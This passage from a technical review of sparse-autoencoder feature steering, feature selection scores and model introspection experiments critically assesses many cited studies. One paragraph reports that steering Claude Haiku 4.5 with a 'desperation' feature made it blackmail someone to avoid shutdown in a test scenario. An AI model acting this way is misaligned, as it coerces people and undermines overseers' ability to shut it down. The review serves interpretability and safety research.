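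$$\frac{(1+1-1)\times\frac15\times\frac14}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11.$$

Real rows aren't perpendicular, so this doesn't prove that the overlap produced the result. But it shows that a consistent value of about 0.12 could come from the choice of words rather than from how models handle knowledge.

Galeone and colleagues also combined the two directions by rotating the detector 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal in 55 real questions. This shows that the combined vector works, but not that the rotation was responsible, because they compared it only with no steering. In the earlier test for choosing the angle, the unrotated detector produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question out of 20.

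They contrast this with a case where one direction both detects and controls. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block markers. They subtracted the model's output row for the marker from its row for an opening brace. The resulting direction separated prompts that led to markers from prompts that didn't, and adding it in late layers removed the markers from all 32 test answers. None of 100 random directions did so. But even here, a direction they built from the model's activations was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

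They conclude that the cosine between a detector and a steering vector doesn't predict whether steering will work, which fits Park and colleagues' argument that angles have no guaranteed meaning. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest cosine of the four models, but at 0.20 the two vectors were still close to perpendicular. It also refused every question about an invented thing without any steering. Comparing how well a direction detects a concept with how well it steers the model is more informative. The direction that controlled the format was also an almost perfect detector of it, while the refusal direction separated invented from real things with an AUC of only about 0.7. An interpreter can make this comparison for any feature by measuring how well its steering direction detects the concept, then using it to steer toward and away from the concept.

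## Choosing a feature to steer or to hold responsible for an answer

People usually choose features either to control a model or to explain an answer it has already given. To control a model, they need a feature that reliably adds a concept to whatever the model writes. To explain an answer, they need to find the features without which it would have been different. Activating examples provide a shortlist for either purpose, since only a small share of an SAE's features are active on any given text, but choosing from that shortlist requires evidence about the features' effects.

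### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed two scores for sorting features. Both start from the feature's vocabulary projection. Let $\ell$ be the 20 tokens that the projection ranks highest. For the input score, one takes up to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and collects the most active token from each in a set $T$. The score is the share of these tokens that are also in $\ell$:

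$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, one runs the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steers with the feature. The push is ten times the largest activation that any feature has in the current state. One then finds whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is

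$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p.$$

The rank hardly matters in practice. If a token has a probability of 0.01, at most 100 tokens can be at least as probable, so with a vocabulary of about 256,000 the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore close to the highest probability that steering gives to any of the 20 tokens. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU.

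Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few individual features scored high on both.

Feature 9508, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. With moderate steering, the model continued "She saw a" with text about a teacher who taught someone's son, which the researchers count as no effect. With strong steering, it kept repeating "school". Feature 8827, in layer 22, shows the reverse pattern, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Its projection consists of forms of "hair", and at the best steering strength the model wrote about a girl in the crowd whose hair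 was a mess.

Feature 9508 is a detector, but it also affects the output. The word "school" should become more likely after "primary", and steering with the feature seems to have had the same effect. (The teacher in the weaker sample may be an early sign of it.) The output score doesn't capture this effect because the top of the feature's projection consists of forms of "primary". Some features with high values on both scores behave similarly. One with "contact" at the top of its projection made the model write "lenses", and one with "have" at the top made it write "been". A feature with a low output score therefore doesn't make the model write the words in its projection, but it may still affect the output in other ways.

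Their first test of the output score has the same limitation. They had the models continue 50 neutral openings, such as "I once heard that", for up to 20 tokens, and measured "generation success", the average number of tokens from $\ell$ in each text. Without a filter, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing features at random made no significant difference. But both measures test whether steering promotes the tokens in $\ell$, the output score on one prompt and generation success on 50 others. The result therefore shows that the effect carries over between neutral prompts, but not that $\ell$ describes the effect well. A feature that changed the tone of a text without using these words would score low on both measures.

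### How much the filter added on AxBench

AxBench provides a more independent test because its judge model checks for a named concept rather than for tokens from the projection. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature from layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths, then scored the chosen strength on five more. The table compares their scores, out of 2, with those from the original AxBench study. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

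| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
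| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's main claim is that selecting features by output score makes steering two to three times better. At layer 20, this compares a score of 0.546 with AxBench's 0.191. But when the researchers repeated the experiment without any filter, they already scored 0.293, so the filter itself multiplied the score by 1.9. At layer 31, the filter multiplied the score by only 1.2, and about three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench came before any filtering.

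They suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge model is unstable. The choice of steering strength may also have contributed. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, the AxBench study used one strength for all features, whereas Arad and colleagues chose a separate strength for each concept.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven because the filtered average covers only concepts whose features passed, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all concepts. If the concepts left after filtering are easier to write about, every method would score higher on them. At layer 20, the scores also fall from 0.373 to 0.338 as the threshold rises, then jump to 0.546, which suggests that the averages are noisy. Even with these problems, prompting still ranks first, scoring about twice as high as the best filtered features.

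Layer 20 is near the middle of this 42-layer model. Its features scored higher than those from layer 31 with the strictest filter, but lower with the two looser ones. Features with high output scores are rarer in the middle of the network, but an interpreter who finds one there has no reason to reject it because of its layer.

### Later tests of feature selection

In 2026, two groups tested how much the output score adds to other evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen had used the score, with a threshold of 0.001, as one step in their pipeline for matching features to Stack Exchange topics. When they removed this step, steering became only modestly worse. The features selected without it also steered better than random features when both sets kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that carefully matching activations to labelled text can find useful features without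 any causal evidence.

Liu and colleagues compared filters on 500 AxBench pairs from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Their agent described what activates each feature and what it promotes, and a language model used these descriptions to judge whether the feature was likely to steer towards the AxBench concept. Every filter chose among the same generated texts, so only the selection differed. They plotted the average steering score against the share of pairs retained and compared the areas under the curves. Their filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter.

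This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier gain at layer 20 of the larger model. That gain came mainly from the strictest threshold, whereas an area averages over strict and lenient filtering. The amounts are also small, since 23.2% of the unfiltered average of 0.140 out of 2 is about 0.03.

A more basic problem is that the output score compares a feature's effect with the feature's own projection, never with the concept the user wants. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features with reliable descriptions of both their inputs and their effects, and the two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7% of the features. One feature is active on text about tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Puglia, which might satisfy someone who wanted travel writing. Another is active on the word "progress" and promotes British usage such as "whilst" and "enquiry". If steering with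 it made "whilst" very probable, its output score would be high, but the feature would be useless to someone who chose it for its label.

Steering methods that combine many features need a way to rank them. The usual practice is to take the features whose activations differ most between examples with and without the target behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests this practice on tasks such as making text more positive or less toxic, and reports that success stopped rising, and sometimes fell, as more features were used. It also tries keeping the top 50 features and replacing the next 50 with a random choice from those ranked 51 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these sets worked better than the original top 100. With so many attempts, a few would probably have done so by luck, but the result does suggest that small differences in rank carry little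 information. Replacing some selected features with close neighbours of the top ones improved success by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points.

### Predicting whether steering will work

It would save effort to know in advance at which layers a concept can be steered, or whether it can be steered at all. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens for this. One collects prompts that each have a correct one-word answer, applies the output matrix to the internal state at layer $l$, and counts how often the correct answer comes first:

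$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the top token of } W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x_i^{l}) \text{ is correct}\big].$$

In Gemma 2 2B, this accuracy was zero for five kinds of question in layers 0 to 15, and it rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Difference-of-means steering followed the same pattern. When Billa steered towards "Paris" at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13 had no effect. A trained probe would not have revealed this difference between layers, because it classified the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing.

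Billa then compared 24 concepts with two possible answers each. The highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Much of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two models, though it was at least 0.84 in the other three. An earlier comparison of more varied question types had found no significant correlation ($\rho$ = 0.18), and Billa found the strong relationship only after giving every concept the same number of answers and a similar format. A user who wants to steer an arbitrary concept is in a situation closer to the earlier comparison.

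These tests cover only single-word answers and difference-of-means vectors. They also count a high probability of one word as success, which favours layers close to the output. Templeton and colleagues extracted the Golden Gate Bridge feature from the middle layer of their model. A low $A_{\text{lin}}$ at a layer is therefore a reason to expect difference-of-means steering to work poorly there, but not to rule out SAE features from that layer.

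Other predictors use the feature itself. Khan and colleagues found that decoder crowding roughly predicts the strength a feature will need, but it doesn't predict whether steering will have the intended result. The method in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) generates only the first few tokens with steering, then runs the same tokens through the model without it. A classifier uses measurements from both runs to predict whether steering will succeed. If such predictions are accurate for new features, an interpreter could reject a poor combination of feature and strength without generating full texts.

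### Agents that choose by activation alone

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well features chosen by activation alone can steer. In each of 20 tasks, an AI agent received a concept, such as text in Portuguese or a job posting, and had to find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write test sentences and see which features they activated, but could not steer. It submitted one feature, which the benchmark scored on sentences and prompts the agent had not seen.

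The activation score measures how well the feature separates text with the concept from controls, which include close alternatives such as English text about Portuguese. It is $100 \times (2\,\text{AUC} - 1)$, with a minimum of zero. For the steering score, a judge model rated how strongly the concept was present in the output, from 0 to 4. The baseline is the higher of two average ratings, one without steering and one from steering with a random direction of the same norm. The score is 25 times the amount by which the feature's average rating exceeds this baseline, or zero if it doesn't.

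The researchers tested ten agents and compared them with reference features chosen by experts. On activation, the best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91, and the expert features scored 98.92. On steering, the best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47, and the expert features scored 57.75. These steering scores correspond to gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 points in the judge's ratings.

The Portuguese case, the most detailed that Tan and colleagues report, gives less support than they suggest to their view that a feature can detect a concept very well and still fail to produce it. The agents whose features produced no Portuguese at all had mostly chosen poor detectors. Claude Opus 5's feature was more active on an English test sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese version (3.81), and three other agents' features were active on an English warranty statement but inactive on an ordinary Portuguese passage about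 rain. The features that distinguished Portuguese well also steered well. One of these, submitted by GPT-5.6 Sol, was only weakly active on Portuguese and ranked far below the expert's choice on activation strength, yet it scored 88.8 on steering compared with 85.0 for the expert's.

The experts also had advantages that could account for part of the gap. Some of their features came from public collections already known to steer well. The researchers kept the experts' features at a fixed reference strength but calibrated the strength of other features to limit broken text. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that searching by activation often misses the best feature for steering, but it doesn't show why.

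The agents' contrastive tests are still worth copying when drawing up a shortlist. Claude Opus 5 found that a feature scoring 32.92 on sentences about cats also scored 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", and rejected it because it detected the letters "cat". The next step should be to choose a steering strength for each remaining candidate on one set of prompts, then steer with it on separate prompts like those in the intended use. Text quality should be scored separately. In the task about property listings, Kimi K3 chose a broader feature than two other agents did and got a higher steering score, but 52.5% of its outputs degenerated, compared with 32.5% for the other two.

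### Detecting medical emergencies without correcting the answer

Correcting a model's mistakes is a harder form of control, because the intervention has to change the wrong answers without changing the right ones. In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the task was to recognise patients who need urgent care in a set of 400 short cases, 144 of which described a hazard. By the researchers' count, Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the hazards and missed 79. A linear probe on the model's internal states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

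They then tried to use the internal states to correct the misses. They trained an SAE on layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and clamped the top 20 to their average activation on the hazards that the model had recognised. This had no effect, even at twice that activation, and all 79 misses remained. The best method added the difference between the average states for recognised and missed hazards. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 misses (24%) and spoiled 4 correct answers. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and spoiled 5, no better than a random direction, which corrected 7 and spoiled 7.

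Another experiment used Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of labelled medical concepts. Changing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses and spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and spoiled 29 correct answers, so the corrections from changing the hazard concepts probably came from disturbing the model in general.

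Basu and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but doesn't act on it, and they put the gap at 53 percentage points. That figure subtracts the share of hazards recognised from an AUC, which measures something else. The AUC may also overstate what the model knows about medicine. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 132 of those 200 were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, and only 12 of those 200 were. A classifier that could only tell which half a case came from would have an AUC of

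$$\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256} + \frac12\left(\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{68}{256} + \frac{12}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83.$$

The probe did better than this, so it presumably detected more than the source of the text. Testing it within each half would show how much more.

In addition, many of the answers counted as errors may have been correct. The researchers used a list of keywords to decide whether an answer recommended urgent action, and the list left out phrasings such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined list raised the share of hazards counted as recognised from 45% to 73%, or about 40 more cases. Roughly half of the 79 "misses" may therefore have needed no correction. Since the best steering vector came from the difference between "recognised" and "missed" cases, it may partly represent a difference in wording.

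The SAE result is the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on only 62,662 token states, and an average of 1,455 features were active per token, compared with fewer than 300 in the far larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Clamping random features also changed no answers, which suggests the intervention was too weak to test anything. The study still gives a good reason not to assume that errors a probe can detect can also be corrected. As Basu and colleagues suggest, such a probe could be a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person.

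### Finding the feature responsible for an answer

To explain an answer that a model has already given, the interpreter can use attribution to shortlist features and then ablate the leading candidates. Guo and colleagues found that attribution predicts the direction of an ablation's effect well. Features that look the same in their activating examples and vocabulary projections can give very different results.

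*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example from a Claude model. When asked for the color of grass in one word, the model answered "Green". Two features from similar middle layers were active on the same token of the prompt. Both had activating examples about green in computer code and promoted words for green. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged.

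To explain the difference, the researchers looked at which later features each one influences. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what later layers compute instead of rebuilding the current state. In the simplest case, the direct connection from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is the dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$, which measures how much feature $i$'s decoder direction activates feature $j$. Some strong connections never matter because the two features are never active on the same text, so they used TWERA, which weights each connection by how much the two features are active together on ordinary text.

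The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colors in several languages, including one that makes the model write "green". The other feature connects mainly to features for hexadecimal color codes, such as those in web pages. The researchers therefore predicted that inhibiting the second feature would change the answer if the question were about a code. When they asked for the hex value of green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

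They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they inhibited it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different kinds of evidence, several times per group with the features in different orders. If the right feature comes in position $k$ out of $n$, its normalized rank is $(k-1)/(n-1)$, so that 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average:

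| Evidence about each feature | Normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and vocabulary projection | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and later features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating examples alone, the model did little better than guessing. This is partly because the researchers chose groups in which the usual evidence looks similar, so the result doesn't show how well activating examples work in general. Even the best score, 0.355, is modest. It corresponds to an average position of 2.4 in a group of five, where guessing would give 3.

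The sample is also very small. For a group of four, the score from a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.37, so an average over ten groups has a standard error of about 0.12 if the repeated rankings of each group mostly agree. The best score is little more than one standard error below 0.5. Comparing kinds of evidence on the same groups is more sensitive, but ten groups are still few. Goel and colleagues published the work in a collection of early results, which Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

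In another example, the researchers tested candidate "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model usually recognised the scenario as a test and refused. One candidate was connected to features for acting on desperation, and steering with it made the model blackmail. The others were connected to features for discussing desperation, and steering with them did not have this effect. This helps someone decide which feature to monitor, but it only shows that steering with the feature can produce blackmail. The unsteered model refused, so there was no blackmail to hold a feature responsible for.

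The method of inhibition also affects what one can conclude. In the ten groups, the researchers multiplied the feature's activation by a negative number, which goes further than setting it to zero (ablation). The answer might therefore change even if ablation would not have changed it. Before holding the feature responsible, one should repeat the test with ablation and compare the result with ablating other features of similar size.

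If ablating each candidate alone has little effect, one should also ablate them together, because similar features may substitute for one another. Measuring the change in the answer's log-probability is better than checking only whether the answer changes, since a feature may contribute a lot to "Green" even if removing it doesn't change the answer. For three to five candidates and one prompt, these tests are quick enough that there is little need to predict their results from TWERA. Downstream connections are more useful for choosing the next prompts to test, as the hexadecimal question shows.

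## Asking the model to name the feature put into it

In the steering experiments described so far, a person or another model had to read the outputs and work out what they had in common. One can skip that step by asking the steered model what it sees or is thinking of and using its answer as the explanation. This takes one short reply per feature and no corpus. But a model will usually give a fluent answer whether or not the feature influenced it.

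### One feature and a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors and a language model reads these vectors along with text. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the encoders of two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. To explain a feature, they give the encoder a plain white image and add the feature's decoder direction to the state at every position. They then tell the language model that the image highlights some element and ask it to describe that element in one sentence.

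For comparison, the same language model described the five images that most activated the feature, with either the inactive parts masked or the active parts marked by a heatmap. A combined method shows the model these five images while steering with the feature.

To score an explanation, they had a segmentation model mark the part of an image that fits it, and measured the overlap with the area where the feature is active. They also had an image generator draw pictures from the explanation, and computed an AUC for how well the feature's activation separates these pictures from random photographs. The results for the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder were:

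| Explanation from | Overlap | AUC | Mean activation on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| Activating images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 |
| Activating images, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 |
| Both, masked | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 |
| Both, heatmap | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 |

Steering alone scored about as well as activating images on overlap but lower on AUC, and combining the two scored best on the generated pictures. The ranking was the same with InternVL3. In a separate run on 1,000 features, random directions of equal norm had an AUC of 0.44, compared with 0.69 for the real features, so the prompt alone can't explain the scores.

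All of these scores measure how well an explanation predicts what activates the feature, so a steering explanation that correctly describes the feature's effect scores lower if the feature detects something else.

Ferrando and colleagues also argue that steering avoids a bias towards whatever else is in the activating images. For one feature, the activating images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of intertwined branches with berries. Among the 300 features on which the two methods' overlap scores differed most, they counted cases where steering described a background and the other method described an animal. There were 125 such cases in Gemma 3 when the other method used heatmaps. Steering scores zero by construction. Masking the images reduced the count to 23, while adding steering to the heatmaps reduced it only to 116,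 so hiding the rest of the picture seems to be the better remedy.

The most worrying result appeared when the models were asked about the blank image without steering. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a white space, but the 27-billion-parameter version, which gave the best explanations under steering, described a stylized bird in flight. The prompt presupposes that the image shows something, which may be why the model invented a bird. An average over 1,000 features can show that most explanations depend on the feature, but not whether a particular answer of "bird" came from the feature or the prompt.

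### Patching a vector into a question

For language models, the idea goes back to two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes the procedure as taking the internal state at some layer and token and inserting it in place of a placeholder in a new prompt that asks for an explanation. The model then treats the inserted vector as if it were a word. Later work used the same template for SAE features, replacing the placeholder's embedding with the feature's direction.

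Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models a harder task. Lindsey told the models in the prompt that researchers could inject "thoughts" into them, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To create the injected vector, Lindsey took the model's internal state on a prompt about a chosen word and subtracted its average state on prompts about other words. Lindsey then added this vector to the model's state from just before the question to the end of the reply. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

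The wording of the question matters. If the question is "What are you thinking about?", a vector that merely pushes the model to say "love" will produce "I am thinking about love". If the question is whether there is an injected thought at all, the model has to say "yes" before it names the concept, and there is no obvious reason why a vector for "love" would promote "yes". Lindsey checked that the vectors didn't raise the rate of "yes" on unrelated questions. The detection rate was still 18% when the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which makes it less likely that the model was claiming an injection as a pretext for mentioning the word.

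### Noticing a vector without knowing what it means

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in open models and treated detection and naming as separate abilities. They regard naming as less interesting because adding a "bread" direction in a late layer can easily make a model write "bread". Detection involved features that respond to many different injected vectors and suppress later features that promote the answer "No". Naming relied mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

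Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two larger open models with 821 concepts. Their rates leave out incoherent replies. The table gives their highest rates at any layer, which for Qwen come from different layers, along with results from the other two studies:

| Model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not separated | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
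| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | About 40% | Not separated | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

A detection rate means nothing without a false alarm rate. The model without post-training, for example, claimed an injection about equally often with and without one. Some of the false alarm rates of zero are also uncertain, because with no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

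An interpreter who has just injected a vector already knows it is there and only needs the model to name it. In every study that measured both, models were worse at naming the injected concept than at detecting the injection. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partly read the vector, its wrong guesses should be related to the injected word, but Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

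Even the detection may be less specific than it sounds. At layer 30 and the highest strength, the steered Qwen model answered "yes" on 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, and on 29% it claimed to feel as though it had hands. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at that setting, but at many other layers the model was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

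*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with no injection, in which the text told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the prompt offered a manipulated text as a separate answer, the models failed to distinguish it from an injection. They may therefore be responding to anything unusual. This matters less for interpreting features than for studying introspection, but it is a good reason not to count "yes, I detect something" as evidence about a feature.

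### Training a model to report the vector

Training improves a model's ability to detect and name injected concepts. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on trials without an injection. The training data included random noise vectors, which the model had to reject, and prompts that suggested a different concept from the injected one. The trained Gemma 2 9B rejected 94% of noise vectors. It named the right concept on 89% of trials with a misleading question and on 70% of trials where earlier text primed it with another concept.

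This detector may not work on an SAE feature, though. It was trained on difference-of-means vectors, and its detection rate was close to zero for types of vector that pointed in a very different direction, such as principal components (1%). It might miss a decoder direction far from the training vectors, even one with a clear meaning. Training also reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%.

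*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead trains directly on SAE features. It inserts a feature's vector as if it were a token and asks the model which inputs activate the feature. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add the feature's decoder direction to the state partway through the model and train the later layers to produce the feature's published explanation from Neuronpedia. For features left out of training, the explanations from their best version of Gemma 3 27B agreed with the published ones 52% to 81% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 1% to 3% without training. They had filtered the test features for clear explanations, so agreement would probably be lower on an ordinary sample.

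The published explanations used for training came from activating examples, so if training worked perfectly, the model would describe the "war" feature from business text as "business competition", even though the interpreter had injected the feature and read the output. The trained model is therefore a fast way to predict the result of passive probing, but its answer shouldn't count as independent evidence for that result. It can sometimes correct a label. For example, one feature's published explanation was about lasting and eternal states, while the trained model output "forever", the token on which the feature was consistently most active. But the answer comes from a copy of the model with retrained later layers, so it doesn't show what the direction does in the original.

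### Descriptions that only need to be decodable

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for labels. One model, the verbalizer, turns an internal state $h$ into a text $z$, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a state $R(z)$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

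The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the state. They describe the whole state at one token, and that state usually contains many features. They are therefore more useful for finding out what a model is representing than for naming one direction.

The texts often contain false details. For example, the verbalizer might claim that a passage about a dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on broad themes and on claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims about the input doesn't fall with more training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the texts more useful for predicting behavior but adds unsupported details. In Chen's alternative, the reconstructor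 models the whole range of states that fit a text instead of a single best guess. This preserved the gains and slowed the growth in false details.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a text can identify a state without describing it correctly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for every state about rabbits and "rabbit" for every state about mice. If the reconstructor learned the same code, the reconstruction error could be just as low, even though every description would be wrong. Training discourages such codes by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising departures from that style, but the reconstruction error does nothing to prevent them.

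One of their experiments tests for this. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the text to fit "mouse", reconstructed both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Under the swapped code, the same edit would have pushed the model towards "rabbit". The result supports the reading of "rabbit" in that text, but not the text's many other claims.

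### Separating a reading from a reflex or a guess

Suppose an interpreter injects an unknown feature, asks the model to name it, and the model answers "bread". Later layers may have used the concept in the altered state to answer the question. The vector may instead have raised the logit of "bread" directly, in which case the model would have said "bread" in reply to almost any question. Or the model may have guessed, because the question called for a word.

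To rule out a guess, one should ask the same question many times with the feature, without it, and with unrelated features at the same norm (random directions are a weaker control). What matters is how much more often an answer appears with this feature than with others:

$$\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid \text{this feature})}{P(\text{answer}\mid \text{other features})}.$$

If "apple" makes up 30% of answers with the feature and 28% with other features, the ratio between the two rates is about 1, and the answer is useless as evidence of what the feature represents. If "bread" makes up only 10% of answers with the feature but 0.2% with other features, the ratio is 50. Comparing answers this way can make a model useful even if it names concepts unreliably, whereas an interpreter can learn very little from a single reply.

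To test whether the model names a concept by reading it or because steering directly promotes the word, researchers can stop steering before the answer begins. When Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, detection hardly changed. But for injections at layer 50 and above, the model mentioned the right concept much less often, so much of the apparent naming there had come from steering the model while it wrote. For layers 20 to 40, correct mentions did not drop significantly. Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, which gives continued steering more time to influence the text.

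Stopping early isn't conclusive, because the model can still attend to the altered states in the prompt as it writes the reply, and these may promote the word too. A stricter test is to list several descriptions in random order and ask the model for the letter of the one that fits. A vector that promotes "bread" should not directly promote "C". Some of the wrong options should contain the promoted word. For the feature that was active on "coff", the list could include "text about coffee" and "words that begin with coff". A model that only matched the word "coffee" would choose the first, which is wrong.

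| Control | If the answer is a guess | If the vector promotes the word directly | If later layers read the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the feature with others of equal norm | Same answers | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Stop steering before the reply | Same answers | Word becomes rarer | Word mostly remains |
| Ask for the letter of the right description | Chance | Near chance | Above chance |

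If the feature directly promotes the word the model answers with, that word is still true information about the feature's effect, but a vocabulary projection would usually have provided it with less compute. Even an answer that passes every control shows only how later layers process the direction, not what activates the feature.

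## Combining both kinds of evidence in one description

An explanation written only from activating examples can leave out how a feature affects the model's output. For example, "business competition" leaves out the effect of the feature that promotes talk of war. One remedy is to collect evidence about both what activates a feature and how it affects the output, then write an explanation that covers both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how much this helps, using about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from Gemma 2 2B, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-2 small.

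### Three sources of evidence and two tests

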